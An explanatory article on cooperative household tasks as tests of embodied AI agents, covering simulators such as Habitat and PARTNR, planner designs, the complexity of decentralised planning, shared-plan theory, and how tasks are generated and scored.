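# Cooperative household tasks as a test of how embodied AI agents work with each other and with people

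## What is a cooperative household task, and how does a simulated agent carry one out?

A cooperative household task is a chore, such as clearing a table or putting away the shopping, that two or more agents must finish together in one home. Researchers use these tasks to test how well embodied agents work with each other and with people. An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body. The body can be real, but in most of this research both the body and the house are simulated.

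*Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an embodied agent works as a cycle. Sensors take in the surroundings, a reasoning component interprets them and plans, and motors carry out the plan, which changes what the sensors pick up next. A second agent in the house also changes the surroundings, in ways the first agent may not have seen, and this causes much of the difficulty of shared housework.

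### The toys and the cups

In an invented example, a robot and a human figure share a house. They must put the two toys, a truck and a ball, in a box, then wash two cups and place them on a shelf. Only the human can wash the cups.

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 100,000 household test tasks built at Meta. One task is to move the toys to a toy box and then move two plants to a shelf.

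The invented job has six sub-goals, which PARTNR calls "propositions". These are the conditions that must hold for the job to be done: the truck is in the box, the ball is in the box, the first cup is clean, the second cup is clean, the first cup is on the shelf, and the second cup is on the shelf. They don't specify who does what, so any division of the work is acceptable.

The order of the steps is less free. The toys come before the cups, and each cup must be clean before it goes on the shelf. The robot can physically shelve a dirty cup, but that breaks the instruction. If the toy box has a lid, however, someone has to open it before putting anything in, whatever the instruction says. A good partner can still work ahead within these rules. While the robot puts away the toys, the human figure can find the cups and carry them to the sink, which saves time compared with standing and waiting.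 It just can't wash them yet, because that would break the instructed order.

The two agents also have unequal abilities. Both can walk, carry objects, and open and close things, but in PARTNR only the human can also clean, fill, pour, and switch things on or off. Each agent can hold one object at a time. The robot therefore cannot finish the cups alone, but it can leave a dirty cup by the sink for the human to clean and come back later for the clean one. Passing an object from one agent to another is called a handoff, and here the agents do it by way of a counter.

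Finally, neither agent sees the whole house, a condition called partial observability. In PARTNR's usual setting, both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the toys and cups. Walls and doors hide things. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a closed cabinet, whose contents stay unknown until an agent opens it and finds a cupcake.

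The house is a computer program, and four such programs come up again and again:

- VirtualHome animates human figures in apartments as they work through everyday activities, one simple action at a time.
- AI2-THOR is an interactive 3D world of furnished rooms in which agents can pick up, open, slice and switch on things.
- ThreeDWorld is a general-purpose simulator of virtual worlds, houses among them.
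- Habitat, on which PARTNR runs, puts simulated robots and human figures together in homes with many rooms.

### A planner on top, skills underneath

The robot's controller has two layers. The upper layer is a planner, usually a language model, that picks the next action from a short list: explore a room, go to a piece of furniture, pick up an object, or put it down. The lower layer is a library of skills, ready-made routines that turn an action such as "pick up the truck" into movement.

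The language model does not drive the arm directly. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, found that language models were good at high-level planning and poor at low-level control. Separating planning from control also saves time and money, because the language model, the slow and expensive part of the system, runs only occasionally.

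A skill can be either oracle or learned. An oracle skill uses the simulator's record of where everything is, so it does not fail as a learned robot skill would. A learned skill is a neural network. Chang and colleagues trained one for handling objects. Its inputs are images from a depth camera on the arm, the joint angles and the target's position, and its outputs are speeds for the robot's base and small changes to the joint angles. The simulator still makes grasping easier for this skill by snapping the object to the gripper once the gripper is close enough.

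Studies of coordination mostly use oracle skills. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) uses them so that failures can be traced to coordination rather than to motor control. The drawback is that the simulation leaves out physical mistakes, such as dropping a cup. Actions can still fail, presumably because a planner can request something impossible, such as picking up a cup with a full hand. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of PARTNR experiments with oracle skills in which the average success rate for single actions ranged from about 62 to 94 percent, depending on the planner and the information it had.

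### The world graph

PARTNR's planners take text as input rather than pictures of the house. The text comes from a world graph, which is an agent's record of the rooms, furniture and objects and their locations. The house is at the root, followed by the rooms, the furniture in each room, and then the objects and agents. Each entry also has a position and, where it applies, a state such as clean or dirty, open or closed, on or off.

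At the start of the toys-and-cups job, the robot's graph lists the rooms and furniture, including which cabinet has a tap, but no objects. As the robot moves around, the software adds whatever comes into view. It also records the results of the agents' actions, because a camera can easily miss a cup that an agent has just put down.

A record like this goes out of date. If the human takes a cup off the dining table while the robot is in another room, a graph built only from what the robot sees will still show the cup on the table. Zhang and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own agent's memory.

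Studies differ in how much each graph leaves out, and the term "partial observability" can obscure these differences. In PARTNR, the robot's graph also includes what the human figure sees, so the robot has much less searching to do. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this advantage in their basic setting, where each agent's graph grows only from what that agent sees. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür start the two agents in different rooms with no known movable objects in common. Some other experiments give the planner every object's position in advance, so no searching is needed. A pair of agents that looks well coordinated under one of these arrangements may not look so under another.

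### One agent through its loop

The robot's planner uses a pattern called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". The language model writes a line or two of reasoning, names one action, and receives the result before it reasons again.

On the first call, the planner receives the instruction, the text of the world graph, the menu of actions, and a note that another agent is working on the same task and may already have picked up some of the objects. The graph contains no toys yet, so the planner selects the living room as a likely place to find them and outputs `Explore[living_room_1]`.

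The explore skill walks the robot from one piece of furniture to the next over many simulation steps, the smallest units of simulated time. Meanwhile, the graph records that the truck is on the couch, the ball is under a chair, and a cup is on the coffee table. When the skill ends, the planner gets a message that the action succeeded, along with the new list of objects. It reasons that the toys must be moved first and chooses the truck. Another skill runs, the graph is updated to show the robot holding the truck, and the planner chooses again. Its earlier reasoning and actions stay in the prompt, so the prompt grows with every round.

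At each call, Chang and colleagues' software blocks any output that would not form a valid action on something in the graph, so the planner cannot send the robot after a cup that does not exist. This works only when researchers run the model on their own machines. Planners accessed through a company's interface, such as the Gemini model and the DeepSeek model that Szlatincsán and colleagues used, can still name things that are not there.

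The attempt ends when both agents have declared themselves done or when it reaches a limit. In PARTNR, the limit is 50 planner calls for each agent in a pair with separate planners, or 20,000 simulation steps.

When a language model controls the human figure, the figure runs through the same kind of loop. Walking across the house takes longer than opening a drawer, so the moments when the partners replan "rarely coincide", as Szlatincsán and colleagues put it. If the human figure's skill ends while the robot is halfway to the toy box with the truck, the human's planner has to choose the next skill without information about what the robot will do after the truck. It may leave the ball to the robot and send the human figure to look for the second cup. If the robot's planner later treats the ball as already handled by the human, the ball stays under the chair.

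*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) handles time differently. It has 897 household tasks, built in AI2-THOR, for teams of two to four agents. When the agents plan separately and at the same time, they all choose their actions from the same snapshot of the house, and the software then carries out those actions in a fixed order. Two agents that both reach for the ball will collide, and neither could have known from the snapshot what the other was about to do. In PARTNR, where the timing is staggered, the agent that chooses later may notice that its partner is already on the way, if it can see the partner. Duplicated work is therefore a slightly different failure in the two tests.

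### One planner or two

So far each agent has had its own planner, an arrangement called decentralised control. Each planner must infer what the other agent is doing or be told. The alternative is centralised control, in which one planner receives all the agents' observations and chooses all their actions.

In the example with the toys and cups, a centralised planner can send the robot to the truck and the human to the ball in a single reply. Later it can have the robot carry one cup to the sink while the human washes the other. It never has to predict a partner's next action because it chooses the actions of both agents. The prompt that Chang and colleagues wrote for this planner states that the human can wash things and the robot can only move them. If one agent is still walking when the planner has to answer, the planner assigns it the same walk again.

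Under decentralised control, the robot finds a cup but cannot wash it, so it has to decide what to do next. It could leave the cup by the sink and trust that the human will come, it could wait, or it could look for the second cup, which the human may already be holding.

Theorists model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several agents, each with its own incomplete observations, choose actions that jointly change the world and earn a shared reward. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür recall that solving these is NEXP-complete with two or more separate planners, so theorists expect the worst cases to need time that grows as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the problem. With one planner that has everyone's observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially.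 These results concern perfect solutions in the worst case, and a task like putting away two cups doesn't require a perfect solution. The results therefore help explain why separate planners face a harder problem, but they don't predict how badly those planners will do at housework.

Centralised control is mostly useful as a benchmark for how well a pair of agents can perform when neither has to guess what the other will do. It isn't possible in a home with a person, because a planner can't control the person's actions.

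### How long is "long-horizon"?

Researchers call these tasks long-horizon, meaning that success depends on many actions in a row. How many depends on what one counts.

The length of a PARTNR task can be measured in sub-goals, planner calls, simulation steps or time. Tasks average 4.7 sub-goals, so the toys and cups task, with six, would be a little above average. In Chang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, language-model planners made about 13 to 24 calls per task, and tasks ran for about 1,300 to 12,500 simulation steps. People using a keyboard and mouse took three to five minutes per task. When a large language model controlled both agents, an attempt took an average of 36 minutes of computing time, including planning and simulation.

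The units do not even move together. Chang and colleagues ran the same tasks with two separate planners and changed only what lay beneath them:

| What the planners had to work with | Planner calls per agent | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle skills, object positions from the simulator | 15 | 3,295 |
| Learned skills, object positions from the simulator | 23 | 6,495 |
| Learned skills, world graph from the agents' own cameras | 24 | 12,491 |

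Between the last two rows, the task nearly doubles in length by one measure but hardly changes by the other, and the number of sub-goals is the same throughout. Call counts can also mislead when they are given per planner. A centralised planner made about 21 calls per task, while two separate planners made 15 each, or 30 in total.

These sizes are similar with newer models. The planners that Szlatincsán and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged between about 8 and 28 calls per agent and between 2,794 and 5,486 steps.

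C-WAH, an older set of tasks that Zhang and colleagues introduced in VirtualHome, has 3 to 5 sub-goals per task and a limit of 250 steps. PARTNR's step counts are in the thousands, but each step is only a small movement, while a step in C-WAH is roughly one primitive action, such as grabbing a plate. Tasks in the two sets have about the same number of sub-goals. Zhang and colleagues' tasks in ThreeDWorld use a third unit of length, with a limit of 3,000 frames.

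The number of planner calls is probably the most relevant count for cooperation, because an agent can take its partner into account only when it calls the planner. With oracle skills and separate planners, an agent in PARTNR makes about fifteen calls per task, and each choice commits it for a little over 200 steps on average.

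## Why use housework to test cooperation?

Ordinary chores have several properties that a test of cooperation needs. The most basic is that the work can be divided. If a toy truck and a ball need putting away, either partner can move either toy, in any order or at the same time, so researchers can compare how long the job takes one agent and a pair. Carrying a sofa doesn't allow this comparison because one agent can't lift it alone.

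A team can't rely only on splitting the list, though, because some steps must wait for others. One of Chang and colleagues' instructions is to remove the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates to it. The agent with the plates needs to know how far its partner has got with the candles, but it can't see that from another room. Walls and cupboard doors block each agent's view, so the partners have different information without any artificial rule about who may look at what. Partners also need to coordinate when their abilities differ. A robot that can carry cups but not wash them is useful only if it leaves the right cups where its partner can reach them.

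A partner also makes the house less predictable. An agent working alone can assume that a cup stays where it last saw it. *MAP-THOR* (2024), a set of household tasks for teams in AI2-THOR, argues that single-agent tests miss this kind of change. Feng and colleagues point out that adding agents also increases the number of possible choices. If each agent can choose from 20 actions, a pair has 400 combinations and a team of four has 160,000.

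The remaining advantage is that nearly anyone can serve as a human partner or as a baseline. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, built their theory of joint planning around two people making dinner, partly because almost all readers know the task from experience. They conceded that cooking might not be an ideal job for robots. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, people completed 93 percent of the PARTNR tasks, so impossible or unclear instructions can't explain most of the language models' failures.

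Warehouse work and rescue missions have many of the same properties as housework, but it is much harder to find a few hundred people who already know how to do them.

### When one agent's action changes another's

Chen and colleagues give a formal definition of the link between partners' choices, which they call coupling. Let s be the state of the house and u a skill that an agent might use. Δ(s, u) is the state of the house after the skill has run. F(u, s) stands for whether the skill is possible in state s, how much it contributes to the goal, or what it costs to carry out. A task is coupled if it involves two different agents, i and j, with skills uᵢ and uⱼ such that

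F(uᵢ, s) ≠ F(uᵢ, Δ(s, uⱼ))

In words, something that agent j does changes whether agent i's action is possible, useful or costly.

In the toy and cup tasks, what one agent does can change whether the other's next action is possible, whether it follows the instruction, and how much walking it takes. The robot can pick up the truck from the couch, but not once the human figure is holding it. Putting a dirty cup on the shelf breaks the instruction, but putting it there after the human has washed it completes a sub-goal. The human has to walk a long way to wash a cup that is still on the coffee table, but only a few steps if the robot has left it by the sink.

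This definition is easy to satisfy because it requires only one pair of skills, which two agents already provide if both can reach the truck. Nearly every chore in a shared house therefore counts as coupled, including chores that one agent could easily finish alone. Coupling shows where partners can help or obstruct each other, but not whether either needs the other.

### Why two planners are harder than one

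In symbols, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) for two agents consists of:

- S, the possible states of the house, such as "truck in the box, ball under the chair, both cups dirty";
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent;
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the house moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), a single reward that the agents share;
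- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the things each agent might observe, and O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that they observe o₁ and o₂;
- T, the number of steps available.

The robot's policy, δ₁, assigns an action to every sequence of observations the robot might have made so far. The human figure's policy, δ₂, does the same for its own observations. Solving the problem means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps. Complexity theorists turn this into the yes-or-no question of whether any pair of policies has an expected total reward of at least K.

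Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided that T is smaller than the number of states. They need that condition only to show that the problem is no harder than NEXP, so dropping it can't make the problem any easier. The result holds even when the two agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state of the house, because each agent has to act on its own observations alone.

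The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that each agent can observe only "cup" or "no cup" and has three actions. Over three steps, an agent's policy must choose an action for each of seven possible histories: one before it has seen anything, two after one observation and four after two. Each agent therefore has 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies, which gives about 4.8 million pairs. Over five steps, there are roughly 4 × 10²⁹ pairs.

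A lone planner also has an enormous number of possible policies, but it can reduce everything it has seen to one set of probabilities about the state of the house and plan from those. With two agents this isn't enough, because the human's next move depends on things the human has seen and the robot hasn't.

The proof relies on the same point. In outline, the environment shows each agent the location of one square on a huge board, and the agent must name a tile for it. The pair loses points if the two tiles couldn't both belong to one valid tiling of the board. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they agreed on a complete tiling in advance. A board with an enormous number of squares takes only a few symbols to describe, and theorists already knew that deciding whether such a board has a valid tiling is NEXP-complete.

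In theory, agents can remove this extra difficulty by talking. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adds messages to the model. It assumes that sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, and that messages arrive at once, without errors, and can carry everything the sender has observed. Under those conditions, telling the partner everything is at least as good as any other way of communicating, because a fully informed team can always work out what a less informed team would have done and do the same. Once both agents have both sets of observations, a single planner could choose the actions for both. The team's problem is then one agent's problem with a longer list of actions, which is PSPACE-complete.

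Real messages don't meet these conditions. In the shorter 2000 version of the complexity paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time when they communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied messages that carry a penalty and found that such messages did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem in the study. Language models discussing a household task are even further from meeting the conditions, since a sentence or two rarely covers everything the sender has observed.

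Ordinary chores may also be far from the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein identified easier classes of problems, including some that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If neither agent's actions affect what the other finds or observes, and the rewards add up, the problem splits into separate problems for single agents. In one of their examples, two robots must meet at a fixed spot, and each can take its own best route there. A robot tidying toys upstairs while a person sorts books downstairs is close to this. The task with toys and cups is further from it because both partners handle the same cups, though even there most actions don't change what the partner can do.

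Settling for a plan that is good enough doesn't always make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues (2003) that approximating the best solution is in the same complexity class as finding it, though this result also concerns the worst case. These results support the fairly modest claim that an agent that does chores well alone won't automatically do them well with a partner, so researchers have to test whether it does.

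### What a shared plan requires

A Dec-POMDP defines which pair of policies is best, but it doesn't specify what the partners would have to believe and intend to act as a team. Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory addresses this.

In one example, Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan layers the lasagne, but she does need to know if he is about to use the only pan, because they can't both use it at once. Making the dessert requires more shared knowledge: each must know how they are going to make it and know that the other knows.

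Grosz and Kraus derive a set of requirements from cases like this. The partners must share a belief about the recipe, meaning the steps that make up the job, though they may not know all of them yet. Each partner must intend that the whole job gets done and that the others succeed in their parts. Each step needs its own plan, which may belong to one partner or several. Plans usually start out incomplete, so the partners fill them in and revise them as they work.

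A robot acts differently when it intends its partner to succeed. If it only aims to get the cups into the kitchen, it can leave them anywhere on the counter. If it also aims for the human to succeed in washing them, it will put them within reach of the tap and keep the sink clear. Grosz and Kraus treat avoiding conflicts as necessary but not sufficient for collaboration, so a robot that only stays out of the way would not meet their standard.

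Two agents can pass a household test without meeting that standard. If each works through the whole list as if it were alone and skips whatever is already done, the house will still end up tidy. Such agents aren't necessarily bad partners, since Grosz and Kraus offered SharedPlans as a specification for designing collaborative agents and said that it wasn't a complete description of how people collaborate. But the fact that agents can pass this way is a good reason to examine how a pair reached the goal as well as whether it did.

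### Kitchens, sofas, robot arms and Minecraft

Other tests isolate parts of cooperation that housework combines. Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game in 2019, puts two cooks in a small two-dimensional kitchen. Both can see the whole kitchen, so they hardly need to search or remember. The hard parts are timing, dividing a repetitive job and not blocking the only path to the stove. The game is also simple enough for people to play alongside the agents, and much of the research on human partners started with it.

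FurnMove is closer to a pure test of synchrony. In *A Cordial Sync* (2020), Jain, Weihs and colleagues had two simulated agents move a piece of furniture through a room together, which works only if they choose compatible movements at the same moment. Suppose that going left or right around an obstacle is equally good. If each agent tosses its own coin to decide, they choose the same direction only half the time, whereas sharing one coin would make them always agree. Agents that choose their actions independently can fail to coordinate in this way however well each has learned its part. The paper's remedy, SYNC, gives the agents several sets of action probabilities and a shared source of randomness for picking the same set. In a simplified grid version with three agents, those choosing independently never succeeded, while those using SYNC succeeded in about 58 percent of attempts.

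PARTNR barely tests this kind of cooperation. Its agents carry one object each and replan at different times, so they almost never have to act at the same moment.

*RoCo* (2023), by Mandi, Jain and Song, uses language models to coordinate and plan for several robot arms in six manipulation tasks at a table. The arms share a small space, so each arm's plan must account for the others' reach and movements, a physical problem that oracle skills in a simulated house largely hide. But there are no rooms to search, and an agent is unlikely to lose track of a partner across the table.

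Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build with blocks, is at the opposite extreme. Chen and colleagues list two recent sets of Minecraft team tasks, TeamCraft (2024) and *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025). The work is easy to split between teammates and can take much longer than clearing a table. But agents also have to know how the game works, including which materials make which tools, so a team may fail as much from not knowing the game as from poor coordination. For the same reason, people who have never played are a poor baseline.

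Housework is a compromise among these. A single chore can involve searching, dividing the work, waiting and handing things over, all with objects that people already understand. But failures are hard to diagnose. If a cup is still dirty at the end, the pair may have divided the work badly, lost track of the cup or misread the instruction. Chen and colleagues deal with this by building each CoCoBench task around one main kind of coupling. In one family of tasks, for example, several agents have to share a single knife to prepare food.

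### Couldn't one agent just do it alone?

A single agent could do most chores alone, which is the main objection to using them as tests of cooperation. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, define a problem as requiring cooperation if the team can solve it but no single member can. If one member can, the others only affect efficiency, for instance by shortening the makespan, the time until the last agent finishes.

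Zhang and Kambhampati also worked out when cooperation can be required. It can arise when agents differ in their skills, their sensors or where they can go. Among identical agents, it can arise from one-way routes or from actions that undo the conditions for the next step. They illustrate the last case with a diamond in a guarded room. Taking the diamond locks the door, and the switch to unlock the door is outside, so a thief needs an accomplice. A balcony door that latches behind whoever steps out would create a similar problem at home. They proved that if none of these conditions holds, any single agent can reach the goal.

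One robot could do a great deal of housework alone. If two identical robots can walk back and forth freely, they don't need each other to move toys into a box. Requiring them to move the toys before the cups doesn't change this, because one robot can follow the order by itself.

Researchers usually try to make cooperation necessary by including steps that only one partner can do, such as washing, but this can leave only one partner dependent on the other. In the toys-and-cups job, the robot can't finish without the human figure, but the human figure has every ability that the robot has. It could do the entire job alone, so the job doesn't require cooperation by Zhang and Kambhampati's definition. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, who use the same arrangement, write that neither agent can solve their tasks alone, but in their own list of actions, the humanoid can do everything the robot can do and more.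 For each agent to need the other, each would have to lack an ability that the other has. For example, the robot might be the only one able to reach the top shelf.

The one-sided version still tests whether the robot's planner takes its partner into account. The robot depends on the human to wash cups, so a planner that keeps trying to wash them itself, or never leaves them where the human can wash them, has failed that test. This version also resembles the situation designers of home robots have in mind, where the person could do everything but would like to do less.

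Keeping the agents in separate areas is a stronger reply. In CoCoBench's cross-zone tasks, one agent works where the objects start and another where they must end up, and every object has to pass through a shared surface or container between them. MECoBench, another household test from 2026, also has a design with separate rooms. Zhang and Kambhampati use a similar delivery problem. Each truck has to stay in its own city, so a parcel going from an address in one city to an address in the other needs both trucks. However capable an agent is, it can't get an object across such a boundary alone, so a successful attempt must include a handoff.

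But the boundary also means that the partners don't have to decide who does what, or whether a handoff is worthwhile. In CoCoBench's handoff tasks, the actions available to each agent determine whether it supplies objects or collects them, though the agents still have to keep pace with each other. Such boundaries are also rare in homes, although a staircase would create one for a robot on wheels.

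Zhang and Kambhampati's analysis assumes that actions take no time and happen one after another, so it leaves out other ways a task can require a partner. Some tasks need two people to act at the same time, such as lifting a heavy sofa. A deadline can also make a partner necessary. If guests arrive in ten minutes and clearing up takes one person fifteen, the job needs two people even though either could do every step.

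Optional cooperation still seems worth testing. People rarely need help to clear a table; they help each other because it's quicker. Helping well also means noticing when help would only get in the way, which a forced handoff can't test. But when cooperation is optional, a high success rate proves little about how well the agents cooperate, because one may have done all the work. To find out whether the second agent helped, researchers need to know how long the first would have taken alone.

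## How are the tasks built and scored?

A household test task consists of a furnished house, an instruction, and a way to check whether the agents carried it out. A small team can write a few dozen of these tasks by hand. To get 100,000 tasks for PARTNR, Chang and colleagues had language models write both the instructions and the scoring programs. They then had to find and fix the models' mistakes.

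### From one house to 100,000 instructions

To create the tasks, software loads one of 60 simulated houses into Habitat, lists its rooms and furniture, and gives the list to a language model, Llama 3 70B, along with a catalogue of objects that the simulator can place. The model is told what the robot can't do and prompted to write five instructions that a person and a robot could carry out together. It also writes a starting arrangement for each instruction, so that the necessary objects are in place, such as dishes in a living room that has to be cleared of them. The software then adds unrelated objects as clutter.

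Next, the simulator tries to set up each task. It rejects a task if the instruction mentions a room the house doesn't have, such as a living room, or needs an action the simulator doesn't support, such as folding. At this stage, Chang and colleagues discarded or edited about 90 percent of the instructions the model wrote freely. The remaining instructions were repetitive, with many involving dishes and kitchens, so people rewrote instructions to include other objects and to balance the types of task. This left 1,000 tasks that people had corrected and the simulator had verified.

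The language model then used these 1,000 tasks as examples. Given one task and a description of another house, it adapted the task to that house, so that clearing dishes from the living room might become clearing toys from the bedroom. Only about 10 percent of the adapted instructions needed discarding or editing. This produced 100,000 training tasks in 37 houses, 1,000 validation tasks in 13 others, and 1,000 test tasks in the remaining ten. A planner trained on these tasks is therefore tested in houses it has not seen before.

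Adapting an example takes little effort, but the new task tends to copy the example's structure. Chang and colleagues removed the nouns from 10,000 training instructions and found that 5,193 were still unique, as were 800 of 1,000 in the validation set. So PARTNR has far fewer than 100,000 different kinds of chore, although its tasks also differ in where the objects and agents start.

The tasks come in four types:

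- In a constraint-free task, either agent can do any part in any order. An example is moving all the dirty plates to the sink.
- A spatial task specifies how objects should sit relative to each other, such as books side by side on a shelf.
- A temporal task specifies an order, such as returning the plates to the kitchen before tidying the living room.
- A heterogeneous task includes something that the robot can't do, such as washing the dishes before they go on the shelves.

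A task can belong to several types. The toys-and-cups job, for example, is both temporal and heterogeneous. The exception is a constraint-free task, which by definition belongs to no other type.

### The scoring program

Another language model, CodeLlama 70B, writes a short Python program for each instruction. The program specifies the sub-goals (propositions), when to check each one (dependencies), and limits on how the agents may meet them (constraints).

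Each sub-goal is a yes-or-no test on the simulator's record of the house. The tests cover whether an object is on, inside or next to something, which room it is in, and whether it is clean, full or switched on. Two objects count as next to each other if they overlap in height and are no more than half a metre apart horizontally, so a cup 60 centimetres from a plate fails the test even if most people would say it was next to the plate. An object counts as being in a room if at least a quarter of the points at its corners and centre lie within the room's boundaries.

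To see how the parts fit together, take a shorter version of the toys-and-cups job: put the truck and the ball in the toy box, then wash a cup and put it on the shelf. The house has two cups, and either will do. In simplified notation, the program might look like this:

```
Sub-goals
0  is_inside(truck, toy_box)
1  is_inside(ball, toy_box)
2  is_clean(cup_1 or cup_2)
3  is_on_top(cup_1 or cup_2, shelf)

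Constraints
order:        0 before 2, 1 before 2, 2 before 3
same object:  2 and 3 must use the same cup
at the end:   0, 1, 2 and 3 must still hold
```

Without the same-object constraint, the agents could wash one cup, put the other on the shelf dirty, and pass. If the instruction is to put a candle on each of two tables, a different-object constraint stops the agents from putting both candles on one table. The last line of the program is a final check that sub-goals still hold, so the agents get no credit for a toy that the robot puts in the box and later takes out. This check leaves out sub-goals that are meant to be temporary, such as a cup being in the sink on its way to the shelf.

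Some tasks need dependencies, which control when the program checks each step. Suppose the agents have to take a cup from the table to the sink and then return it to the table. The cup starts on the table, so a program that checked everything from the first moment would count the return as already complete. A dependency delays that check until the cup has been in the sink. Other dependencies allow a check only while some condition holds. For instance, if two plants belong next to each other on a shelf, the program tests the distance between them only while both are on the shelf.

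The program checks the order of events by reading the whole sequence of simulated states instead of just the last one. Chang and colleagues rejected BDDL, an existing language for defining household tasks, because it can't express conditions that change over time.

### A tidy house that fails

Now suppose that the human figure finds a cup early and washes it while the robot is still looking for the ball. The step numbers here are invented:

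| Sub-goal | First true at step | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in box | 400 | Yes |
| Cup clean | 900 | No, because the ball was not yet in the box |
| Ball in box | 1,000 | Yes |
| Same cup on shelf | 1,300 | Yes |

Percent complete is the number of sub-goals met while following the constraints, divided by the total number of sub-goals. Here it is 3/4, or 0.75. Success is 1 if percent complete is 1, and 0 otherwise, so this attempt scores 0 for success. The toys are in the box and a clean cup is on the shelf, as required, but the agents didn't follow the instructed order.

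A pair that did everything in the right order but left the clean cup by the sink would also score 0.75 and 0. Because a mistake in timing and an unfinished job can get the same two scores, the program also produces a short explanation of what went wrong. Human participants saw this explanation after a failed attempt.

Percent complete is the share of sub-goals completed, with all sub-goals weighted equally however hard they are. Putting two toys from the same couch into a box next to it can earn half the credit for a task even if the remaining sub-goals are much harder, so the score shouldn't be read as the share of the work done.

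### How many of the tasks are sound?

Only about half of the scoring programs that CodeLlama wrote from scratch were correct. Chang and colleagues raised this to 92 percent by including in the prompt the corrected program for the instruction that the new task was adapted from.

They estimated the accuracy of the adapted tasks by having people inspect 100 of each type:

| Share correct | Constraint-free | Spatial | Temporal | Heterogeneous | Average |
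|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 89% | 87% | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| Scoring program | 97% | 85% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Both | 86% | 74% | 85% | 85% | 83% |

The figures for the instruction and program both being correct come from multiplying the other two figures, which assumes that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. If the errors tend to occur in the same tasks, somewhat more than 83 percent of the tasks are correct in both respects.

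The most common fault in the instructions was mentioning something that isn't in the house, such as a washing machine. Some instructions were contradictory, such as one to put scissors on the coffee table and a bowl next to them on the counter. Others were too vague to score. "Set the table for dinner" doesn't specify which table to use or how many people are coming, and the agents have nobody to ask.

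Faults in the scoring programs are more worrying because they can cause a correct performance to be scored as a failure. One instruction was to move an electronic cable to the bedroom, but the program required it to be on the bed. Agents that put it on a bedroom desk would have followed the instruction and still failed. Programs also attached ordering rules to the wrong sub-goals. For example, if a shirt and trousers should lie side by side on a counter before going into a dresser, a program might require them to be side by side in the dresser.

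People checked every validation and test task and 2,000 of the training tasks for correctness. Chang and colleagues put accuracy at 98 percent after human correction and filtering. To make checking easier, they built a tool that draws each task as a diagram of rooms, with arrows for the objects that have to move. In a trial with 22 people, checking with the diagrams was 2.6 times faster and 8 percent more accurate than checking text.

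It is less clear whether people checked the other 98,000 training tasks. Chang and colleagues write that people attempted all the tasks, with up to six tries before a task was thrown out, but the human trials they report cover only the validation and test sets. It seems safest to assume that about one in six of the unchecked tasks has a fault. An agent trained on the full set would then get some wrong feedback, though this matters little for comparing planners on the validation or test tasks. Chang and colleagues took their own training examples from successful attempts at the 2,000 checked tasks.

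### Measuring how the agents worked

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and researchers usually report it with the average percent complete. Chang and colleagues call both measures "agent-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on who did what, so the same program can score one agent, a pair or a larger team. But neither measure shows whether the agents cooperated, which has to be measured separately.

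Simulation steps measure how long an attempt takes. They should be read with the success rate, because a pair that wrongly declares the job finished after one toy will use very few steps.

Extraneous effort is meant to measure wasted work, such as moving an object irrelevant to the task or repeating something the partner has already done. Chang and colleagues define it in two ways. In the main text of their paper, it is the share of successful actions that did not raise percent complete. Taken literally, this would count most useful work as waste. If a robot walks to the truck, picks it up, walks to the box and puts it down, only the last of its four actions raises percent complete, so its extraneous effort would be 75 percent. In the appendix, it is the share of completed object moves that were unnecessary, and the same robot would score zero. The appendix probably describes what they calculated,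 because they report values as low as 4 percent for language-model agents, which would hardly be possible if every walk and pick-up counted as waste.

Task offloading is the share of sub-tasks that the robot takes over:

task offloading = sub-tasks done by the robot / all sub-tasks done

Chang and colleagues suggest that the robot's share of the work should be close to 0.5 in a well-coordinated team of a person and a robot, but an even split isn't obviously the right target. In the shorter toys-and-cups job, the robot can do everything except the washing, which would give 0.75, and a person who bought a robot to do less housework might prefer that. The average in the simulated experiments also covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out cases in which the robot took on a lot of work and failed.

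A further measure, exploration efficiency, counts the steps before anyone picks up the first object. Despite its name, a lower value is better.

### MECoBench: the same chores with and without boundaries

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller test built around a controlled comparison. It has 96 tasks in VirtualHome, each in two versions, for a total of 192 cases. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room. In the sequential version, the software divides the home into zones according to where the objects start and where they have to go, and assigns each zone to a different agent. To move an object between zones, one agent hands it directly to another no more than two metres away, instead of leaving it on a table.

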